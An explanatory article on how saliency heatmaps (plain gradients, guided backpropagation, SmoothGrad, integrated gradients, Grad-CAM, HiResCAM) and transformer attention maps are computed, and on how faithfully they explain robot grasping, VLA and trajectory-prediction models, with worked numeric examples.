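# Saliency heatmaps and attention maps as explanations of robot perception

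## What are these heatmaps, and what are they asked to explain in a robot?

Saliency heatmaps and attention maps are coloured overlays on a robot's camera image, depth image or traffic scene. Engineers use them to show which parts of the scene a neural network used when it recognised an object, chose a grasp, moved an arm or predicted a path. In a typical case, a robot arm grasps a mug by its handle, and an engineer computes a map for that moment. The handle is red and the table is blue, so the engineer concludes that the network "looked at the handle".

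That conclusion matters because handles are hard to grasp. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes them as thin, curved and different from mug to mug, so that a small error in position results in an empty grasp or a collision. An arm has some chance of grasping a new mug if it steers by the handle, but may miss if it steers by something else.

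Saying that the network "looked at the handle" can mean three different things. It can mean that the output depends on the handle, so the arm would move differently if the mug were turned to point the handle the other way. It can mean that numbers computed from that patch of the image went into calculating the motion. It can also mean that a person doing the same job would have looked there.

None of these claims implies the others. A network can read from the handle and then multiply the result by nearly zero, so that turning the mug doesn't change the output. Its output can also depend on the mug's shadow, where few people would think to look. The engineer can tell from the map only whether a person would have looked in the same place, because she has compared it only with her own idea of the task.

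Vision-language-action (VLA) policies turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. After training on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, they succeed at its tasks more than 90% of the time. But *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that they fail when somebody moves the object by a few centimetres, even though the object stays in view and the instruction stays the same. The paper raises the question of whether such a policy acts on the object at all or replays a trajectory towards a location. If a mug was always in the same spot during training, a heatmap could highlight its handle even though the robot arm was only replaying a path.

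### The machinery behind the maps

A neural network can be treated as a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for "mug". Training sets the function's internal weights. There are often millions or billions of them, so nobody can tell what the function responds to by reading them.

A gradient is the slope of that function. If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the mug score by 0.002, the gradient of the score at that pixel is about 0.2. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient at every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated the use of gradients with a simple model in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is much more complicated than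 a weighted sum, but for very small changes to a given image it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe gradients as measuring the effect of infinitesimal changes to the input. Removing a mug's handle is a much larger change, so the gradient may not predict its effect on the score.

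Many vision networks are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters over the picture and produces feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a pattern occurs at each place, such as an edge in the early layers or perhaps something like a handle in the late ones. The late grids are coarse. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computed its heatmaps from the last set of feature maps, which had only 14 by 14 cells in the networks it used, and stretched the result back over the image. This stretching produces the soft blobs familiar from robotics papers.

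Transformers work on tokens, which are vectors that each stand for one piece of input or output, such as a square patch of the image, a word of the instruction, a car in a traffic scene or an action still to be computed. Each layer updates a token with a weighted mixture of the information in other tokens, and these weights are called attention weights. Some tokens do not correspond to anything visible. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a robot model, the vision component turns the camera picture into patch tokens, a class token that summarises the whole image, and a register token that has no patch of its own. The model then combines these with the words of the instruction and a learnable "reasoning" token.

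A VLA policy uses these parts to control a robot arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines it as a vision-language model, already trained on web images and text, that developers fine-tune to output actions. Most such policies take in the instruction and one or more camera images, and those that handle objects also take in the robot's joint and gripper state. They usually consider only the present moment. A trajectory predictor instead forecasts the path of a vehicle or person from past motion, the road map and nearby road users, so its "image" is often a drawing of a traffic scene in which each car and lane is a token.

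### Four kinds of output

A gradient heatmap explains one number, which someone has to choose. The choice is easy for an image classifier, because the network computes a score for each class and the engineer can take the score for "mug". Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the number could also come from a caption or the answer to a question, as long as the network computes it by differentiable steps. This made it possible to use the method on robots, where the choice is much less obvious.

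A grasp network, for example, predicts where to place the gripper, at what angle, and how wide to open it. An engineer can request a heatmap to explain either the chosen grasp's score or its angle, and different pixels may matter to each.

An arm action is harder to explain with a heatmap because it consists of many numbers. SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, plans 50 steps at a time, and *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) lists seven numbers for each step: three for the gripper's movement through space, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing. That makes 350 numbers for one decision. The pixels that matter for closing the gripper at step 40 may differ from those that matter for moving it sideways at step 1. *Perception Stitching* (2024) got around this by replacing Grad-CAM's class score with the log-likelihood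 of the recorded action, a single number for how probable the policy makes that action. The resulting map no longer separates reaching from gripping.

Predicted paths raise the same difficulty. A trajectory predictor typically produces several candidate paths for a car, each a series of future positions with a probability attached. An engineer who wants to know why the model expects a left turn needs a heatmap that explains a probability, but to learn why the path ends in a particular lane, the engineer needs one that explains a position. An attention map doesn't require choosing an output number, though the engineer still has to decide which token's attention to show.

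### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which helps describe the problem with the mug. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heatmap is faithful if its bright regions are the ones the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language systems, where the maps colour words. They treat any such map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and that claim can be false.

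The standard illustration comes from image classification. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master. Its example uses horse pictures from PASCAL VOC, a widely used image collection. About a fifth of these pictures carry a watermark in the lower left corner. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a classifier had learned to recognise horses by the watermark and failed without it.

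Suppose an engineer has two maps for one of these pictures. The first highlights the watermark, so it is faithful, but it looks absurd to anyone who doesn't know that the classifier relies on the watermark. The second highlights the horse's head and legs, which is plausible but wrong about this classifier. If the engineer keeps the second map because it looks better, they won't find the fault.

An odd-looking map is not necessarily faithful to the network. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows a photograph of a dog sitting with a book. The network's top answer is "greyhound", but the Grad-CAM map for that answer marks only the area of the book. Either the network used the book in a strange way or the map describes the network poorly, and we can't tell which from the picture. Because there is no known correct explanation to compare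 the map with, testing its faithfulness requires changing the input or the model and observing what happens.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human judgement nor labels that people supply can replace such tests, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those marked by humans. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) similarly compares image encoders, the parts of a robot model that process the camera picture, by how much their Grad-CAM maps overlap with masks of the objects and the gripper. This overlap may well help identify which encoder suits manipulation, but it still measures plausibility, since the masks show what the task involves and contain no information about what any particular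 policy used.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating a map's faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation short of the full model loses something, so a critic will always find a counter-example. They proposed degrees of faithfulness, which can differ between tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the definitions and the idea of degrees. The idea suits robots because a map method might work well while the arm approaches the mug but badly once the gripper hides the handle.

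### Three pictures that look alike

Red on a mug handle can come from three quite different calculations.

A saliency heatmap scores how much each part of the input mattered to one chosen output, usually using gradients. For a robot, it is evidence of whether the output depends on a particular part of the input, such as the handle of an object, at least for small changes to that input.

An attention map shows how strongly one token read from each of the others. *VLA-Trace* (2026) makes one for a robot arm by averaging the action tokens' attention to each image patch, and treats the result as a measure of which regions the policy uses to decode actions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They argue that such maps indicate where a model focuses but do not establish that its actions would be different without those regions. Their caution seems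 right, because a policy can read from a region, such as an object's handle, and ignore that information later.

A grasp-quality map is the grasp network's own output, not an explanation of it. It scores each pixel as a place to grasp, so a red handle is one with a high score. The reason for that score may be elsewhere in the image, such as in the body of the mug. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good grasp. In the robot trials of *Orientation Attentive Robotic Grasp Synthesis with Augmented Grasp Map Representation* (2020), the predicted grasps for a mug centred on the handle, and the robot sometimes failed to pick it up. Some newer models output other maps of this kind. *Premover* (2026) predicts a "focus map" of the object named in the instruction, and this map often spreads to nearby handles and lids. One could compute a saliency heatmap for a grasp-quality score or a focus score,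 and it might highlight a different part of the image.

Readers have to check the method to know how a heatmap was computed, because the literature uses the names inconsistently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that authors also call saliency maps "attention maps", and *Perception Stitching* uses "attention heatmap" for an image computed entirely from gradients and feature maps.

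### Why engineers draw them

The most obvious reason to make these maps is debugging. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, give the example of a person on a search-and-rescue mission who has to decide what to do when their robot partner fails or does something unexpected. For a robot arm, a map can suggest where to start looking for the problem. In a cup-stacking task described by Zhang and colleagues, the robot relied more on background, texture and shadows in failed trials, and more on the arm and the cups in successful ones. They made their maps by masking parts of the image and measuring how the robot's action changed, which tests what the action depends on more directly than attention maps do.

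Engineers also use heatmaps to find shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answer in the training data but are not what the task is about. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which made the researchers suspect that the network was relying on gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, which supported their suspicion. The heatmaps were valuable here despite being implausible, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns more generally against using plausibility as the sole measure of an explanation.

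Researchers also use heatmaps to compare models. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares saliency maps from several network designs and finds that those from its preferred design are more concentrated around the object and the gripper. The paper presents this as consistent with its measured results, which is about as much as a comparison by eye can support.

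Heatmaps call for most suspicion when they are used to reassure. *WorldGuide* (2026) shows attention maps in which action tokens attend mostly to task-relevant regions and hardly to wall tiles or clutter, and takes them to demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Low attention to wall tiles is a reason to expect such immunity, but demonstrating it would require changing the tiles and watching the arm. *FEWT* (2025), which uses Grad-CAM on a two-armed robot, states that its maps do not prove that action decisions are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, and they had in mind a judge reading a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. A safety engineer who approves a robot because a heatmap highlights the handle is in a similar position.

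The practice came to robotics from image classification. Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and found that the bright pixels could help to locate the object. Grad-CAM extended the idea to captions and to questions about images. Researchers then applied saliency maps to agents trained by trial and error, mostly on Atari games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes that work as largely exploratory, with only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically. Researchers working on robot arms adopted the gradient methods along with convolutional networks. Attention maps came later, with transformers, and drawing them takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes the weights when it chooses an action.

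## How is a gradient heatmap computed, and what do its colours mean?

A gradient heatmap starts from one number in the network's output, such as the score for "mug". Software works backwards from that number to calculate gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the image, or of a layer inside the network, affects it. Methods differ in how they process the gradients along the way and in where they stop, so they can produce quite different maps from the same network and photograph, and red on the mug's handle means something different in each.

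### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues ran the image through the network, took the score S for one class, and ran one backward pass to get the slope of S for every input value. A colour pixel has three input values and so gets three slopes. They kept the largest and dropped its sign:

pixel's value in the map = max( |∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue| )

A pixel with slopes of 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.4, the largest of the three when signs are ignored. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. The heatmap shows only this sensitivity, which doesn't fully explain why the network recognised a mug.

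A map that omits the slope's sign doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that dropping the sign gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggested that this is because the sign can differ for the same kind of object, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. The sign is informative when the object always has the same colour, as in a collection of white handwritten digits.

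A gradient heatmap can be computed from either the raw class score or the probability that the network reports. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score when they generated images to represent a class. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "mug" can rise just because the score for "bowl" has fallen. A heatmap of the mug's probability could therefore highlight a bowl elsewhere on the table.

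Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots that are somewhat denser on the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes themselves were erratic. They took one photograph and changed it in tiny steps towards a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the slope at a single pixel varied widely along the way. A robot's heatmaps may therefore show different dots for two camera frames that look the same.

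### Guided backpropagation

Most convolutional networks contain a great many ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. An ordinary gradient gets back through a ReLU only if the number that went forward into it was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, which is that the slope coming back must be positive too. With z for the number that went in and g for the slope coming back, the two rules are:

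plain gradient: pass g if z > 0, otherwise pass 0

guided backpropagation: pass g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise pass 0

The aim is to show only the evidence in favour of the output. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant and explains that a pixel shows up only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every slope positive.

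Suppose a pixel x feeds two ReLUs and the output is 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x). For positive x, the plain gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, but guided backpropagation's extra condition discards the −2 and gives 3. This output always equals ReLU(x), and guided backpropagation would give 1 for a network that computed it with a single ReLU. The map therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Guided backpropagation can also get the sign wrong. If the output is ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x), brightening the pixel lowers the output, but the pixel still gets a score of +1.

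Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method, guided backpropagation, does not compute a true gradient. Wang and colleagues call its failure to show negative influence a clear drawback. It also distinguishes poorly between objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used it to map one photograph for "tiger cat" and for "boxer", the two maps were very similar, although one should have highlighted the cat and the other the dog. Guided backpropagation maps show fine detail that coarser methods lack, which probably accounts for much of their appeal.

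### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues dealt with the noise by averaging. They made n copies of the image, added different random noise to each, computed the plain gradient map M for every copy, and took the mean:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × the sum of M(x + noise) over the n noisy copies

Adding noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. The resulting map shows how sensitive the score is, on average, across images very similar to the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this makes it slightly less local than the plain gradient.

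It is hard to say whether the averaged map is more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare theirs with, so they judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images. They conceded that the scattered pixels might really be central to how the network decides. If so, averaging removes accurate information about the decision, since the robot acted on the one image its camera took and not on fifty noisy copies.

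The noise that SmoothGrad adds may push a nearly white pixel past white, to a value that no camera produces. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples leave noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts their proportion as high as 12.62%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends keeping the noisy copies within the valid range, which avoids some of this problem.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

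Averaging over nearby images doesn't help where the score has stopped rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave x dark, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. Engineers call this saturation. Something similar can happen once a mug's handle is clearly in view. The score is already as high as it will go, so small changes to the handle make no difference, and a plain gradient map shows the handle as unimportant although the score would collapse without it. SmoothGrad has the same problem unless its noise is large enough to bring x below 1.

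Sundararajan and colleagues' answer was to add up slopes along a whole path. The engineer picks a baseline, which is an input that stands for "nothing there", and blends it gradually into the real image. At each step the software computes the gradient. The score of pixel i is the average slope along the path times the distance the pixel travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

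Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, so integrated gradients attribute the whole rise to x.

The pixel scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. An integrated gradients map divides that difference among the pixels, and *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes a pixel's share as its cumulative sensitivity along the line.

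The software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With 5 evenly spaced steps the example gives 0.8, and with 25 it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the right total and to use more steps if they don't.

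The check confirms the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among the input values. Wang and colleagues note that there is only one prediction but an unknown score for every input value, so infinitely many maps have the right sum. Further conditions narrow the choice. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted any two networks that compute the same function to get the same map. Integrated gradients guarantee this, but guided backpropagation does not, as the example with 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) shows. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SmoothGrad among the methods that meet this condition.

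Even then, the attribution depends on the choice of a straight path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both start from a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input. Shapley values assign half to each, because they average over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

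### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline affects the scores more than the choice of path. With the same function and the same input of 2, x gets a score of 1 from a baseline of 0, 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, and 0 from a baseline of 1, because the output is already 1 at that last baseline. All three scores are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that contains no trace of any object and has a score near zero. They usually used a black image. Random noise would also qualify, though they expected black to give cleaner edges.

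A black baseline has the serious weakness that black objects get no score, however much the network relies on them, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for any map that multiplies slopes by pixel values. A network may correctly recognise a black ball on a white background, but the map will never highlight the ball. This matters for robots because their grippers are often black. A white baseline causes the same problem for white objects, such as white mugs.

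Many depth cameras record a missing reading as zero. For these cameras, an all-zero depth image represents a sensor failure rather than an empty table. An engineer could instead use an image of the actual table with nothing on it. The map would then show what difference the mug made, along with the effect of any other change between the two images, such as a shadow.

A robot's output may also have no neutral value to start from. A classifier should give a black image a low score for "mug", but a driving network has to produce some steering angle for it. If that angle is 5 degrees and the angle for the real road is 12, the map divides only the 7-degree difference among the pixels, not the full 12 degrees the car steered.

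### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues stopped the backward pass at the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Grad-CAM gives each feature map A a single weight, the average slope of the score over all the map's cells, and then adds up the weighted maps:

weight αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The result shows where the network found patterns that, on the whole, raise the score. Suppose there are two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −1:

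| Cell | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The bottom right cell counted against the class exactly as strongly as the top left counted for it, but in the finished heatmap it looks the same as the two empty cells. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects and the maps located the class less well without the ReLU. They also showed that flipping the sign of the gradients maps the evidence against the class. In this example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and only the bottom right cell lights up.

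The averaging can also hide differences between cells. Suppose one feature map has two cells, both with an activation of 3, and the slope of the score is 1 at the first cell and 0 at the second. The average slope is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives each cell 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and colours both the same, although a small change at the second cell would not affect the score.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed fixing this with HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own slope, giving 3 and 0 in this example. They proved that if a network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM heatmap shows exactly what each cell added to the score. Many common classifiers, including standard ResNets, average each feature map down to one number before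 the fully connected layer. All cells of a map then have the same slope, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical heatmaps.

To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin altered two networks to leave out that step and compared the methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the cells' true contributions for every kind. HiResCAM had zero error, but only because its formula is the definition of a true contribution here. Forty-two online workers also compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which. For most kinds of object, they found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less faithful map was often the more plausible one. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

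HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, as networks that turn a robot's camera image into an action often do. In these networks, a slope of zero may result from saturation, as in the single-input example, and HiResCAM would then leave out a cell that mattered.

### What changes for a robot

The number that an engineer chooses in place of a class score also affects how to read the map.

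The log-likelihood that *Perception Stitching* used is convenient because it covers the whole action at once, but its slope behaves oddly. The policies in that work predict a mixture of bell curves over possible actions. With a single bell curve that has its centre at μ and a fixed width σ, the slope of the log-likelihood of a recorded action a is:

(a − μ)/σ² × the slope of μ

Suppose the policy predicts a movement of 2 cm to the right, with a width of 1 cm. If the recorded movement was 2.5 cm, the factor in front is +0.5. If it was 1.5 cm, the factor is −0.5, every slope changes sign, and after Grad-CAM's ReLU the heatmap shows the opposite evidence. If the policy predicted the recorded movement exactly, the factor is 0 and the map is blank, unless the policy also predicts the width. In that case, the map shows what made the policy more certain, not what made it move right.

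A heatmap for one component of the action is easier to interpret, as long as the engineer keeps track of the sign. Suppose that positive steering values mean right, and that a parked car on the left contributes +2 and a cyclist on the right contributes −2. The two cancel out, so the network drives straight on. Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps the parked car in the heatmap and removes the cyclist, so the engineer may conclude that the network missed the cyclist. The standard heatmap is more misleading when the car steers left, because it shows only the evidence for steering right. Which side disappears depends only on the sign convention. The engineer can run Grad-CAM a second time with the gradients flipped, or leave out the ReLU and draw the two directions in different colours.

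Grasp networks often output a whole grasp-quality map. To explain one grasp, the engineer runs the backward pass from the value at the chosen pixel. Starting from the sum of the whole map would instead explain how graspable the scene is in general.

The endpoint of a predicted path has a forward and a sideways coordinate. It makes sense to draw a separate heatmap for each, because the car in front may mostly affect the forward coordinate and the lane markings the sideways one. Many trajectory predictors take in the positions and headings of road users instead of pixels. The slope for another car's position is in metres per metre, and the slope for its heading is in metres per radian. Adding the two to get one colour per car implicitly sets a conversion between metres and radians.

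The network's design can also make a Grad-CAM heatmap meaningless. The policies in *Perception Stitching* use a spatial softmax, a layer that turns each feature map into the average coordinates of its activity. These coordinates stay the same if every cell of the map rises by the same amount, so the slopes over the cells always add up to zero. With two equally active cells at positions 0 and 1, for example, the coordinate is 0.5 and the slopes are −0.25 and +0.25. Grad-CAM averages these slopes and gets a weight of 0. A Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the feature maps immediately before such a layer therefore contains only rounding errors, which the colour scale may stretch into an apparent pattern. HiResCAM avoids this problem by keeping the slopes separate. Using feature maps from earlier in the network also avoids it.

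### From numbers to colours

The numbers still have to become a picture, and several decisions at this stage change what a viewer sees.

The first limit is the heatmap's resolution. *Perception Stitching* uses images of 84 by 84 pixels and a ResNet-18 vision network. The standard ResNet-18 halves the width and height five times, which leaves a grid of 3 by 3 cells. Each cell stands for a block of about 28 by 28 pixels, and its value depends on an even larger area. One cell could easily contain a mug's handle, a gripper finger and a piece of table.

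Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. Halfway between a cell with value 1 and a neighbour with value 0, the heatmap shows 0.5, although the network computed nothing for that spot. Any match between the smooth outline of the red area and the curve of a handle is therefore a coincidence.

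Selvaraju and colleagues offered a sharper version called Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. The result shows details such as a cat's stripes, but all the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, and the result inherits that method's faults. Multiplying the gradients by the image itself has a similar effect. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge.

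Colour scaling also strongly affects how the map looks. A few pixels often have far larger slopes than the rest, and if they set the top of the scale, almost the whole map turns black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, about 70 pixels then share the brightest colour, however much their slopes differ.

The colours mean different things in different papers. In the usual overlay, red means important and blue means unimportant. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, they drew evidence for the grade in green and evidence against it in red. Smilkov and colleagues took the difference between the maps for two objects, so their blue marks pixels that matter more to the second object, and grey marks pixels that matter to neither.

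Most Grad-CAM software also rescales every heatmap so that its largest value is 1. Two cells with values of 2 and 1 therefore give the same picture as two cells with values of 0.002 and 0.001. As a result, nearly every frame has a red spot, even when the camera image hardly affected the action and the policy was relying on the position of the robot's joints. In a video of a robot reaching for a mug, the red may stay on the handle while the handle's influence on the action drops to almost nothing. Using one colour scale for the whole video, and printing each frame's largest value before rescaling next to it, would make the drop visible.

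## How is an attention map computed, and what does it leave out?

The weights in an attention map set how much each token takes in from the others. The map doesn't show what those other tokens contain or how the rest of the network uses that content, both of which also affect the output.

### From queries and keys to an output

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update an action token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token it can read from. The comparison is a dot product, so the score is high when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write the calculation as:

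A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a query, and O is the layer's output. Each row of A contains the weights for one reading token. An attention map is one of these rows, or an average of several, drawn over the image.

Suppose an action token reads from a background patch, an object patch and a gripper patch, with scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 16, 3 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 20. The weights are therefore 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

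The layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Values are long vectors in a real network, but single numbers are enough here. If they are 0 for the background, 4 for the object and −4 for the gripper, the output is:

0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The attention map would colour the background red and the object pale blue, although the background adds nothing to the output.

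It is tempting to conclude that the background doesn't matter. If an engineer sets its value to zero, the output indeed stays at 0.4. But if she deletes the background token, the softmax shares out the full weight between the two remaining tokens. Their weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output jumps to 3 − 1 = 2.0. The same two interventions on the other tokens give:

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output with value set to 0 | Output with token deleted |
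|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Object | 0.15 | 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Gripper | 0.05 | −4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

The background is the least important token if the engineer sets values to zero and the most important if she deletes tokens. Both results are correct, because setting the value to zero removes only the token's contribution, while deleting the token also removes its share of the attention weight, which had reduced the weights of the other two tokens. Painting over the background in the camera image is a third intervention, which changes the patch's key as well as its value. A token's importance therefore depends on the intervention, and an attention map doesn't correspond to any of these three.

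Trained networks put large weights on some tokens that add little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a language model that gives a lot of attention to the marker separating two passages of text. They compared the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that those weights multiply. For the separator, the rank correlation was −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors, which largely cancelled the weights' effect. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

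Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In the example, the lengths are 0, 0.6 and 0.2. Using length correctly removes the background from the map, but it doesn't show that the gripper pushes the output in the opposite direction from the object.

Attention can also look the same when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a particular word. Where the pressure to produce the word was highest, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction 1.1% of its attention when it disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator that the model uses the information.

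### Drawing the map for a robot

A robot policy computes far more attention weights than one picture can show, so whoever makes the map has to choose among them. Each layer has several heads that run the calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices, and every head has a row of weights for each token.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, drew maps for a VLA policy called π0. The policy divides a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and produces its actions by gradually refining random noise. Cui and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the heads and over some of the refinement steps, then combined the layers with a method called rollout, described below. They averaged the resulting rows for the first few action tokens, arranged the 256 patch weights in a 16 by 16 grid and enlarged the grid to the size of the image. The enlargement produces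 the smooth outlines, as it does with Grad-CAM.

The attention map leaves out the register tokens, because only patch tokens have a fixed place in the image. This is reasonable, but the map then doesn't show how much attention went to tokens other than the patches. If 90% of an action token's attention goes to the instruction and the robot's joint state, the remaining 10% can still span the full colour scale once the software rescales the map.

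The choice of reading token changes what the map shows. For the same policy, *Gaze Prompts* (2026) used the words of the instruction as the reading tokens, to see which regions the model associates with them. *VLA-Trace* draws both kinds of map and treats them separately, because a policy could associate the word "mug" with the right patch and still use little information from that patch when computing the action. *ATA* (2026) used only the last reading token at a single layer.

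Zhang and colleagues compared their masking method with an attention score from the vision encoder of a related policy, π0.5. They scored each image patch by summing the attention it received from all the tokens in that encoder. Because the encoder processes only the image, a map of these scores stays the same when the instruction changes from "pick up the mug" to "pick up the spoon".

Averaging over action tokens loses information too. The policy in *VAT* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has a separate token for each of seven numbers in each of eight future actions, so an engineer could draw 56 maps for one decision. *VAT* averages over the action tokens and heads. The resulting map is easier to look at but no longer separates one movement from another.

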